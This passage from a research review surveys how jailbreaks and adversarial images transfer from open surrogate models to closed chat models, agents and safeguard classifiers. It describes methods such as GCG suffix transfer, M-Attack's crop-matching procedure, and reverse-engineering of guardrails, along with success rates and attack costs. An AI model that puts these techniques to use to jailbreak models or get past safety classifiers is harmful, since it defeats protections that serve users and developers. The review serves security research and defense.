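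As the student trained, known jailbreaks that were strong against it worked better on the teacher. Angell and colleagues also used GCG to compute new suffixes on each student before and after training. The suffixes computed after training transferred better in all three student-teacher pairs, at every level of strength they checked.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation across 20 models, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But it does not isolate similarity as the cause. The fine-tuning changed the student in other ways, and the gains in transfer did not closely track the gains in similarity. The test also counts only jailbreaks that are strong on the student. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, the jailbreaks that still counted would be stronger in general, and their success on the teacher would rise even without greater similarity.

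The three teachers were open models used as substitutes for closed ones. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach, ShadowBreak, on two closed OpenAI models. With GCG suffixes, success against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 AdvBench requests rose from 0% to as much as 92%, but success against the newer GPT-4o mini never exceeded 4%. With readable prompts, success against GPT-4o mini rose from 30% to as much as 50%, but only from 3% to 5% on a set of more specific harmful requests.

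The rise from 0% to 92% cannot be attributed to similarity alone. GCG had failed completely on the original surrogate, so there was no working suffix to transfer. Fine-tuning on harmless answers made the surrogate both easy to jailbreak and more like GPT-3.5, and either change could have helped. However, being easy to jailbreak was not enough. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned four other open models on the same answers, and suffixes worked on those models at least 96% of the time but never on GPT-3.5. Why suffixes transferred from only one of the five surrogates remains unexplained.

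Some open models had already been trained on a closed model's answers when their developers released them, as LMSYS says Vicuna was on ChatGPT's. None of these studies measured how much that training helps attacks transfer from the released models. Measuring it would require training two copies of the same base model, one on the closed model's answers and one on comparable text from elsewhere, and computing the same attack on both. The base model has to be the same because a new pretraining run alone can change which jailbreaks work, as Chang's results show. Zou and colleagues came closest with their surrogates fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, but they gave no separate result for Claude.

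### Fine-tuning that breaks transfer

Fine-tuning can improve transfer from a surrogate, and it might also be used on a target to prevent transfer. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed such a defense in *TrapSuffix* for Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. They chose 100 tokens that are rare in ordinary text and trained a small set of added weights to steer a suffix search toward them. The loss is lower near these tokens and the gradient points toward them, but the replies the tokens produce are meant to be harmless. The search should then either get stuck or produce a suffix that the defender can recognize because it contains one of the tokens.

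Suffixes computed on each original model with an attack designed for transfer often worked on that model but never on its fine-tuned version. Suffixes computed on some of the fine-tuned models had a limited effect on the originals.

The zero may understate transfer, because Du and colleagues do not count a jailbreak as successful if its suffix contains a trap token. This rule matters a lot when the attacker optimizes directly on the defended model. In that setting, they ran five attacks on the three models with 100 requests each. The defended models gave harmful answers 124 times out of 1,500 (about 8%), but 109 of those suffixes contained trap tokens, so the reported success rate is about 1%. (The paper's abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently confusing a fraction with a percentage.) Without the defense, the average was 53%. A suffix computed on the original model is not especially likely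 to contain a trap token, so most of the drop to zero in the transfer test is probably real.

Ordinary fine-tuning may offer much less protection. Du and colleagues trained specifically against suffix searches, whereas a company that adapts an open model usually trains it for a task. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a predictor using a pretrained model's internal vectors correctly predicts, about 75% of the time, whether a jailbreak will work on a fine-tuned descendant, even one not used to build the predictor. When a company builds a closed product on an open model, anyone can download a close relative of that product.

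Du and colleagues also tested how their defense affects an open model's value as a surrogate. Suffixes from the original Llama 3 8B worked on 20% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14% to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to GPT-4.1 mini. Suffixes from the fine-tuned version lowered the average across these three closed models from 15% to 10.7%. Fine-tuning did not change the average for suffixes from Qwen, and it raised the average for those from Vicuna from 2% to 3.7%. Even where the defense helps, an attacker can choose a surrogate that does not have it.

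## Transfer through images to closed multimodal models

Most closed chat models now accept images as well as text, so an attacker can go back to shifting pixel values by small amounts instead of swapping whole tokens. Carlini and colleagues' image attacks on open chat models all succeeded, but the researchers had those models' weights. Images computed to jailbreak one model have mostly failed on others, while images computed to make a model describe something that isn't there have often fooled the leading closed models.

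### From pixels to the language model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe a typical model that accepts images as three parts in a row:

$$y = L(M(f(I)),\, T)$$

The vision encoder $f$ cuts the image $I$ into square patches and computes a vector for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. The projector $M$, often a small network, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model $L$ uses for tokens. The language model processes the converted vectors together with the text prompt $T$ and generates the reply $y$. The image therefore reaches the language model much as a soft prompt would, but an attacker can upload an image through a chat window and can't enter a soft prompt there.

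Many developers take an existing vision encoder, often a version of CLIP, and train the projector and language model to work with it. LLaVA, for example, joins a CLIP encoder to Vicuna. CLIP has separate encoders for images and captions, trained to match the two, so a photograph of a hen and the words "a photo of a hen" get vectors that point in similar directions. Anyone can download CLIP, so an attacker who wants a closed model to identify a photograph as a hen can alter the photograph until its CLIP vector points in a similar direction to the vector for "hen", without running a language model.

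Zhang and colleagues note that, for the attack to transfer, the altered image must change the output of the closed model's own encoder, whose design the attacker doesn't know. The changed vectors must then pass through the projector and the language model and change the reply.

Encoders agree little about which parts of an image matter. Zhang and colleagues took the 20% of patches that each model weighted most heavily, then divided the number that two models shared by the number that either had picked. A mid-sized CLIP encoder and SigLIP, a similar encoder from another developer, scored 0.095. LLaVA and a large CLIP encoder scored 0.112, which is what two random choices would score on average. The patches that best matched the image's caption overlapped more with those LLaVA weighted most heavily, scoring 0.223. Masking those caption-matched patches also damaged models' descriptions more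 than masking random ones. An attack that changes what the image appears to show should therefore transfer better than one that disturbs the patches a single encoder favors.

### Image jailbreaks that stayed with their model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models that accept images. They optimized each image to make harmful, useful replies more likely across a set of harmful requests, backpropagating from the reply through all three parts of the model to the pixels. They let every pixel take any value, since a user trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need the image to look normal. Claude 3 Opus judged how harmful and helpful the replies were.

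Every image jailbroke the model it was optimized on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The team then optimized images on three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one.

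In these experiments, attacks transferred only between models that were almost copies of each other. Four models had the same encoder, the same language model and the same random starting weights in the projector, and differed only in how much extra data they had trained on. An image computed on the model with the least extra data raised the rate of replies that were both harmful and helpful on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was computed on. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image computed on a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without any attack. Attacking eight near-copies at once raised success on a ninth almost to the maximum.

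An image that jailbroke one model had no effect on that model's closest relative. The team had trained the resistant model's projector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas they trained both together from the start in the other near-copies. The two models had the same vision encoder, which neither training method changes, so they should have computed identical vectors for the image. The jailbreak must have depended on what the projector and language model did with those vectors. This fits Gupta and colleagues' later distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations, because the image was acting like a soft prompt fitted to one model.

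Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search also had too much freedom. There are about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, compared with about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. With so many options, a search can probably find an image that jailbreaks all eight surrogate models but no others, which would explain why optimizing against eight took no longer than optimizing against one. If so, the remedy would be to constrain the search as well as add surrogates. The researchers don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say that a different optimization method might have found some.

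### Matching crops to a target image

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, instead wanted a closed model to describe one photograph as if it were another picture, the target image. Earlier attacks pushed CLIP's vector for the whole altered photograph toward its vector for the whole target image. Li and colleagues found that this approach brought the two vectors closest together on the surrogates but transferred worst, which is another case of overfitting. The perturbations had no recognizable detail, and closed models sometimes described the altered photographs as blurry or abstract.

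Their attack, M-Attack, repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Cut a random piece out of the altered photograph, covering between half and all of it, and enlarge the piece to full size.
2. Cut a piece out of the target image in the same way.
3. Compute vectors for both pieces with three CLIP encoders, and average the cosine similarity between them.
4. Move each pixel value in the photograph's piece by one brightness step in the direction that raises this average, and stay within a budget of 16/255.

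In symbols, the attack changes the photograph $x'$ to raise

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\big(f_j(\mathrm{crop}(x')),\, f_j(\mathrm{crop}(x_{\text{target}}))\big)$$

where $f_j$ is the $j$-th encoder. Each piece has to resemble the target image by itself, so the search can't rely on a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. Random pieces overlap most in the middle of the photograph, and recognizable details build up there. Cropping the target image hardly mattered, but cropping the photograph was essential, and using a single encoder cut success by about 40%. The method is close to the random resizing that Xie and colleagues had used on classifiers in 2018.

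The table shows success rates on 100 photographs at three budgets.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

At 16/255 the attack also succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1, a reasoning model. These rates depend on a lenient test. Li and colleagues had the closed model caption both the altered photograph and the target image, had a language model score how similar the captions were, and counted any score above 0.3 as a success. They also labeled each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered photographs contained at least one keyword 82% of the time, about half or more 54% of the time, and all of them 13% of the time. A success therefore means that the description became more like that of the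 target image, usually without covering everything in it.

### Two verdicts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, got very different results on some of the same models. Their attack, UnivIntruder, computes a single perturbation for all photographs, uses one CLIP model as the only surrogate, and names the goal in words. In the tests on chat models, the goal was "hen". The search makes the change in CLIP's image vector point the same way as the change from the true label to "hen" in CLIP's text vectors:

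$$\cos\big(E_I(x + \delta) - E_I(x),\; E_T(\text{hen}) - E_T(\text{true label})\big)$$

$E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Subtracting the original vectors removes quirks that the photographs share, such as a blue tint. The search also randomly rotates, shifts and partly covers the photographs.

Xu and colleagues altered 100 photographs with a budget of 16/255 and asked each model to classify the image concisely. They counted an attack as successful if the reply named a hen, even alongside the real object. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the easiest model to fool and GPT-4o the hardest, the reverse of Li and colleagues' result.

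| What counts as success | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: captions have a similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 29% |
| Li and colleagues: at least one keyword | 82% | 31% |
| Li and colleagues: every keyword | 13% | 3% |
| Xu and colleagues: names a hen, alone or with the real object | 54% | 80% |
| Xu and colleagues: names only a hen | 16% | 52% |

The scoring rule explains most of the difference for GPT-4o. In another 24% of its replies to Xu and colleagues' photographs, GPT-4o named both the hen and the real object but described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer, which Xu and colleagues counted as a failure. If we add those replies, GPT-4o detected the hen 78% of the time and Claude 80%, so the models differed mainly in how they described it. The 78% is close to the 82% of GPT-4o's descriptions that contained at least one of Li and colleagues' keywords.

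Neither scoring nor chance differences between samples of 100 photographs can explain the gap for Claude. Even the strict count of replies that name only a hen (52%) is well above the 31% that Li and colleagues measured with a loose rule. The tasks differed, however. Li and colleagues gave every photograph its own target image, often a whole scene, and asked for a description, while Xu and colleagues used one common animal for all the photographs and asked for a short classification. Xu and colleagues also optimized their perturbation for 5,000 steps over many photographs, which probably produced a bolder pattern than 300 steps on one. Neither team ran the other's attack, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

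### Changing what a model sees and controlling what it does

Changes in what a model sees may transfer more easily than changes in how it behaves, which could explain why misdescription attacks succeed and image jailbreaks fail. To make a closed model report a hen, an attacker only has to make its encoder produce hen-like vectors, because the developer has already trained the rest of the model to turn such vectors into the word "hen", whichever language model it uses. No developer trains a model to respond to a picture by complying with harmful requests, so a jailbreak image has to produce vectors that happen to push one particular projector and language model toward compliance. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that these vectors change with the details of training.

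In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the images failed to transfer even to language models that had no safety training and so had less refusal to remove. The difficulty seems to lie in steering the reply through the image, whether or not the model tends to refuse.

If this account is right, a misdescription attack should also work with different prompts and on models that reason at length, because the error occurs before the language model starts. The evidence mostly supports this. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show one altered image that led six closed models to reply about a market scene, whether they were asked for a description or an answer to a question. They also found that increasing a model's reasoning effort did not reliably defend against the attack and could even strengthen it. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 35% of the time on Claude 3.7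 Sonnet with extended thinking and 37% without it. They suggest that reasoning happens only in text, after a vision encoder that both versions share.

But the two groups of attacks also differ in method, which could explain much of the gap. Plain versions of misdescription attacks mostly fail too. In Li and colleagues' tests, an earlier attack that matched whole images on one CLIP encoder succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-4o. When Xu and colleagues left out the random transformations, success against four kinds of ImageNet classifier fell from 63–85% to 0.4–11.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized their jailbreak images without comparable constraints, so better-constrained ones might also transfer.

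Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an image attack called UltraBreak in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimize one image on one open surrogate, rotating, resizing and moving the image at every step. They penalize sharp differences between neighboring pixels, and their loss rewards replies close in meaning to the desired one instead of requiring exact words, much like the loosened loss for suffixes. They report a higher average success rate on unseen models than earlier gradient-based image jailbreaks. Their targets included three small closed models: GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

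UltraBreak is only partly a counterexample. Its constraints favor robust structures such as letters and shapes, so the images may transfer because many encoders recognize these structures. The search also tells the surrogate how to begin its reply, so the image may need to contribute less to the jailbreak. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports a more direct counterexample, in which images computed with a randomly chosen open model got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The loss used to compute them includes an approximate measure of how models tend to refuse or produce harm. Image jailbreaks can therefore sometimes transfer to closed models. Showing that they transfer as easily as attacks that cause misdescription would require testing both kinds of attack on the same models with equally careful optimization.

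Planting a chosen answer to a question lies between these goals. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) studies whether teachers could alter the pictures in exercises so that AI assistants give a particular wrong answer. After 100 steps, all six surrogates gave that answer on 70% of the samples. GPT-5.4 Nano switched to the planted answer on 13 of the questions it had answered correctly. This is some control over the reply, but the model may have reached the wrong answer by misreading the picture.

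An altered image can defeat a safeguard by making a model mistake an unsafe scene for a harmless one, without changing the model's refusal behavior. Nie and colleagues altered unsafe images so that they passed content moderation.

### The closed models of 2026

Newer attacks mainly match more features of the altered photograph to those of the target image. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, match groups of patch vectors as well as the single vector that summarizes the whole image. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* extends this attack to IAU-FOA, which sorts the patches of each image into ten groups, pairs groups that resemble each other, and gives less weight to poor matches. At every step, IAU-FOA also computes gradients on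 five copies of the photograph with different brightness and color balance. Average success fell by 18 percentage points without these copies and by 16 without the patch matching.

The table compares IAU-FOA with M-Attack-v2, a successor to M-Attack, on 1,000 image pairs for each closed model. The budget is 16/255, and success requires a caption similarity of at least 0.5, which is stricter than Li and colleagues' 0.3.

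| Closed model | M-Attack-v2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were harder to fool than the older ones, while Google's was slightly easier. In every case, the better attack raised the success rate by more than the newer model lowered it. The weakest attack in the comparison averaged 0.1% on closed models, which suggests that the judge rarely counted unrelated captions as a match. The original M-Attack scored between 21.9% and 53.5% on six closed models from before August 2026. Its fall from 95% on GPT-4o reflects both newer models and the stricter threshold, and nobody has measured the two effects separately. Claude models were the hardest for M-Attack to fool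 in 2025 and the easiest in these tests, so a ranking of companies by robustness may not last beyond one generation of models.

Some of IAU-FOA's results test transfer more strictly than others. The researchers chose three of its settings by comparing success rates on six of the closed models. The attack averaged 85.5% on the 100 image pairs per model that they used for such comparisons, but 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs. The August 2026 test is stricter because it used five models that the researchers had not used to choose settings. The attack averaged 66.7% on these models, which were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and GPT-5.6 Sol and its two sister models.

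Nie and colleagues reached similar rates with a different change. They compared CLIP encoders with the encoders of open chat models and found that the two were more alike at some layers shortly before the last than at the last layer, which most attacks use. Their attack, O-Attack, matches several late layers at once. With three CLIP surrogates, it averaged 77.1% on ten closed models and scored 77.2% on GPT-5.4, while M-Attack averaged 36.2% with the same surrogates. M-Attack scored 29.1% on GPT-5.4 in their tests and 21.9% in the IAU-FOA tests, so rates from the two papers are only roughly comparable.

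It is easier to make a model misdescribe an image than to make it give a chosen description. Zhang and colleagues' attack concentrates the perturbation on the patches that match the image's caption. With three CLIP surrogates, it made GPT-5.4 misdescribe 81.7% of images, GPT-4o 80.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.8%. But their budget of 8/255 is an average over the image, so some pixels can change more. If the caption matched one quarter of the image evenly, the method would allow changes of about 27/255 in that quarter.

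Some newer models are more resistant to older attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small OpenAI models by asking them whether the image and text in altered pairs matched. One earlier attack, SGA, succeeded about 69% of the time on both GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini.

Cleaning the image before the model processes it gives partial protection. Across six closed models, JPEG compression lowered IAU-FOA's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood lowered it to 60.5%, and DISCO, a learned purifier, lowered it to 58.7%. These rates come from the same 100-pair tests, which probably overstate the attack's success. An attacker who expected a particular filter could also include it in the optimization.

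The attacks can work without API access. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered images fooling the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, all three described a picture of pizza as a scene with elephants. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can work there but not how often it does.

As with Chuan Liu and colleagues' large ensembles, some replies counted as errors at 16/255 may fairly describe a faint second picture.

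### Agents that act on screenshots

A misread image matters more when a model acts on it. A computer-use agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, uses a multimodal model to read it and choose an action, and carries out that action. Anyone who controls part of a web page the agent visits can show the model an image. In *AgentHijack* (2026), the attacker controls one visible region of a page that the agent may visit during a harmless task. An attack succeeds only if the agent does real damage on the test machine, such as changing a configuration file or stopping a service. The main experiments compute each patch on the model it attacks, so they show what an attacker with the weights could do and are not evidence of transfer.

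If control is harder to transfer than perception, a patch that makes a closed model issue a particular command should transfer less often than one that makes it misperceive an image. Misperception is enough, though, when it makes the harmful action a reasonable response. Qian and Kang's altered product pictures, for example, only had to make GPT-4o click on the more expensive item. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) also changes which item a computer-use agent prefers, with a budget of 8/255, but it works on the model's internal attention and so needs its weights. JPEG compression cut its success rate to 22.6%, and optimizing the attack for compression raised it to 41.3%, which supports the doubt about filters as a defense.

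An adversarial image can also cause errors long after an agent has seen it, if the agent stores a false description and relies on it. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) attacks agents that keep a long-term memory of what users show them. It alters the images with a version of Jia and colleagues' attack, using three CLIP encoders as surrogates, and each image takes 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics card.

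An attacker targeting an agent that controls a machine in the physical world may want to change one object and leave the rest of the scene believable. *ADVEDM* (2025) designed two such attacks and computed them on four public encoders. Their success was roughly 20% and 30% lower against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 than against models that the attacker partly knew.

Most published success rates on closed models are for images that fill the model's view, but an attacker on a web page usually controls only a small part of a screenshot. A 224 by 224 pixel picture covers about 2.4% of a 1920 by 1080 screen, and the agent's software may shrink the whole screenshot before the model reads it. The attacker also doesn't know what will appear around the picture. The 75.6% success rate on Claude Opus 5 is therefore a better estimate for an agent that opens a photograph than for one that sees it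 as a small part of a page.

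## How much protection withheld weights still give

Earlier sections report how often transferred attacks succeed on closed models, but not how often the same attacks would succeed if the attacker had the model's weights. Without that rate, a 20% transfer success rate could mean that withholding the weights blocks most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, or almost none of them.

### Three success rates on one target

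Suppose researchers choose one target, one set of harmful requests and one judge, and measure how often the target complies in three situations:

- $p_{\text{plain}}$ is the rate when they send the requests alone.
- $p_{\text{transfer}}$ is the rate when they add an attack computed on surrogates.
- $p_{\text{weights}}$ is the rate when they add an attack computed on the target itself.

The share of the direct attack's gain that survives transfer is then

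$$s = \frac{p_{\text{transfer}} - p_{\text{plain}}}{p_{\text{weights}} - p_{\text{plain}}}$$

Suppose the attack success rate is 5% at baseline, 20% by transfer and 80% with the weights. The attacker gains 15 points by transfer and would gain 75 with the weights, so $s$ is 15/75 = 0.2, and withholding the weights blocks four-fifths of the gain. If $s$ is 1, withholding them blocks none of it.

An outsider can measure the first two rates on a closed model, but the third, the success rate of suffixes computed on the model itself, requires its gradients. The third rate matters most when transfer fails. In HarmBench, transferred suffixes worked on only 1.2% of requests to Claude 2. Withholding the weights gave nearly all of that protection if suffixes computed on Claude 2 itself would have worked 60% of the time, but almost none if they would have worked only 2% of the time, because the model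 was then robust to suffixes anyway. Researchers therefore estimate the gap between the transfer rate and the third rate on open models. They attack an open model by transfer, as if it were closed, and then use its weights to measure the third rate.

### Paired measurements

Mazeika and colleagues' 2024 HarmBench tests give the cleanest comparison because they measure all three rates with the same judge and the same 200 requests. One kind of direct attack used a single suffix for many requests, and the other used a separate suffix for each request. The table excludes targets that were also surrogates.

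| Target | Plain request | Transferred suffix | Direct attack, one suffix for many requests | Direct attack, one suffix per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 48.4% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 46.0% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 12.5% | 58.6% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 15.2% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 88.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 82.4% | 46.3% | 56.0% |
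| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 21.0% | unknown | unknown |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | unknown | unknown |

On the two Qwen models and Baichuan 2, transfer achieved between 49% and 62% of the strongest direct attack's gain. Withholding the weights doesn't explain all of the remaining gap, because the strongest direct attack made a suffix for each request, which is easier than making one that works on many. Compared more fairly, with the direct attack that also used one suffix for many requests, transfer achieved between 55% and 75% of the gain.

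Llama 2 70B was much harder to attack. Transfer recovered 42% of the strongest attack's gain, even though the surrogates included two smaller versions of the same model. A single suffix computed directly on the 70B model did worse than the transferred one, so having the weights does not guarantee a better attack.

On Orca 2 7B, the transferred suffixes beat both direct attacks. Someone who holds the weights can also use a transferred suffix, so the true success rate with the weights is at least as high as the transfer rate. Withholding Orca's weights would therefore have given no protection against these suffixes, and withholding Mistral's would have given very little. Neither developer had trained its model specifically for safety, so in these tests withholding the weights helped least where the model had the fewest defenses of its own.

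Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG suffixes. It complied with at most 0.5% of the harmful requests it was tested on when they carried a suffix, even one computed with its own weights. An outsider who saw only the success rate of transferred suffixes could not tell this model from one protected only by the secrecy of its weights.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, more recently tested transfer to the open model Qwen3 8B, which they treated as closed. They computed GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a far smaller model from the same developer. Within ten search steps, the suffixes worked on 99% of requests to the surrogate and 15% of requests to the target. (The paper's description of the set-up names a different surrogate, but its results table and plot both give the 0.5B model.) They did not attack Qwen3 8B using its own weights, but a direct ten-step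 attack on Qwen3 4B, the closest comparison, succeeded 36% of the time. If the two sizes are about equally robust, transfer achieved at most 42% of the direct attack's increase in success rate.

Success on Qwen3 8B rose quickly and then leveled off, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that extra computation would not raise it further. Ten steps are weak evidence for that, since transfer in the 2023 experiments kept improving through the first half of a 500-step run. Ehghaghi and colleagues also generally end a search at the first harmful reply, which the surrogate almost always gave within ten steps. If they applied the same rule here, most searches stopped before they could improve.

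Stand-ins are also much smaller than the leading closed models, and the evidence on whether size affects robustness is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between the two within six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that direct GCG attacks succeeded 99% of the time on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 73% on the 7B version, but they ran short searches, and the larger model may simply have needed longer ones. Neither result is strong evidence about a closed model of late 2026.

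### Cost

Success rates ignore what an attack costs, and Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that cost matters as much. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the effort an attacker must spend to break a system, and measure it in arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. Their version of GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes at each step and computes one gradient, which they count as three more runs, so a step of the search takes about

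$$131 \times 2NL$$

operations. For a text of 100 tokens, that is about 13 trillion operations on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 210 trillion on one with 8 billion. An attacker who uses the small model as a surrogate pays a sixteenth of the price per step.

A direct attack needed an average of 20 trillion operations per request to succeed on half the requests to Qwen2.5 0.5B, and about 400 trillion on the 7B version. A full run over 200 requests took between three and ten hours on a single graphics card, so a hobbyist could prepare suffixes on a small surrogate.

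The attacker also does all of this work offline, so the company sees only the finished messages, perhaps one per request. A universal suffix needs no new search when the request changes. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on an open test system in which classifiers screened a language model's inputs and outputs. A transferred attack succeeded on 33% of requests and an adaptive one on 71%. The transferred attack took 15 GPU-hours to prepare, compared with 507 for the adaptive one, and it sent few queries, so monitoring would be less likely to catch it. The 33% probably overstates what transfer alone can achieve, because the team chose among candidate attacks by checking them on parts of the target. The adaptive attack did not use the target's weights either, so an attacker who can learn from a system's responses may do better than one who relies on transfer.

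Gradients may not be the best way to attack weakly defended models. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested ready-made jailbreak templates, which require neither the target's weights nor a surrogate. On Qwen2.5 7B, the templates succeeded on half the requests after about 23 trillion operations, compared with 400 trillion for GCG. After ten attempts, they had succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 73% for GCG. Hiding the weights of such a model blocks GCG but not the templates.

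Keeping weights secret may matter more once a developer has trained a model to resist readable jailbreaks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training by reinforcement learning. Prompts that another language model repeatedly rewrote succeeded 98% of the time on the original and 75% on the retrained version, while the success rate of templates fell only from 86% to 83%. The success rate of direct GCG attacks, which use the model's weights, rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers think this happened because the extra training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything in the training data. A closed model trained this way would look safer to outsiders but depend more on the secrecy of its weights.

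All of these rates come from a small automated judge. In one of the paper's examples, the judge counted a harmless guide to sharing open-source software as a successful jailbreak, so the rates may be too high. Comparisons between attacks or between models are probably more reliable, as long as the judge makes similar mistakes on each.

### Safeguard classifiers

Many services screen messages with an open-weight safeguard classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard. This gives attackers white-box access to the first barrier even when the chat model behind it is closed.

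*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) exploits this to cause false alarms. The attacker alters harmless photographs and posts them online. When a user uploads one, the classifier flags it as unsafe and the service refuses a legitimate request. The attacker does not know what text the user will type with the photograph, so the method works mainly on the image. It runs many unsafe images through the classifier's vision encoder, then changes the photograph until its vectors resemble those of the whole group. Matching a group keeps the perturbation from copying the quirks of a single unsafe image.

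Shi and colleagues' attack succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on four open classifiers that accept images and text when it had access to their weights. When the researchers used the resulting images against a different classifier, the rate was 0.7% to 3.7%. This is the widest gap among the paired tests, and it suggests that a service could get much more protection by using a classifier that attackers cannot download. However, the attack was designed for someone who already has the target's weights. Attacks on chat models transferred much better when they used several encoders and random crops, so a version built for transfer might narrow the gap.

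Transfer between text classifiers varies with the data. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tested Llama Guard 2 on texts altered to fool four small toxicity classifiers. Among texts about demographic groups that had fooled a small classifier, 8% to 15% also turned a correct verdict from Llama Guard 2 into a wrong one. Of those that were toxic, which are the ones an attacker wants to get through, 31% to 42% did so. On a second set, of rude online comments, the rate was only 1.8% to 3.1%, because there were few correct verdicts to overturn. Llama Guard 2's policy does not cover ordinary rudeness, and it recognized only about 6.5% of the toxic comments in that set before any attack.

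Attackers can also train a copy of a private classifier on its answers. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), such copies predicted the decisions of three commercial systems with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.96. An accurate copy is a promising surrogate, as distilled chat models have been, but AUROC doesn't measure whether attacks that fool the copy also fool the original.

### Open releases of safeguard models

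OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that decides whether a message breaks a given safety policy. *Claudini* used it as a target for AI agents that design suffix searches. Over 100 rounds, an agent proposed a search method, ran it on a single harmful request and used the result to improve the next version. The researchers then tested the finished methods on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

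The best of 33 existing methods got 48% of these requests past the classifier. The best methods from two independent agent runs reached 75% and 80%. The test used only 40 requests, so 80% is 32 successes, compared with 19 for the older method. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, so the result shows how much attackers can gain from automated trial and error when they have the weights. An attacker who gets past the classifier must still jailbreak the model behind it.

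The main text of *Claudini* reports no test of transfer to any closed classifier. The transfer it describes is algorithm transfer. The researchers developed some of the search methods on three small models and reran them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist hidden instructions. The best method succeeded 100% of the time on that model, but each run used the model's gradients, and the paper states that its methods work only with gradient access. The 80% therefore measures $p_{\text{weights}}$ for one public classifier. It gives no $p_{\text{transfer}}$ for the classifiers that protect OpenAI's own products, and nobody outside the company can measure how closely those resemble the public one.

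McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to make their safeguard classifiers as unlike as possible any surrogate an attacker could use, for instance by fine-tuning on private data or starting from a pretrained model that nobody else has. They also recommend tight control over the classifiers, which rules out publishing the weights of a deployed classifier or a closely related one, or offering either through a separate moderation service. Finally, they suggest making every refusal look alike, so that an attacker cannot tell which part of the system blocked a message.

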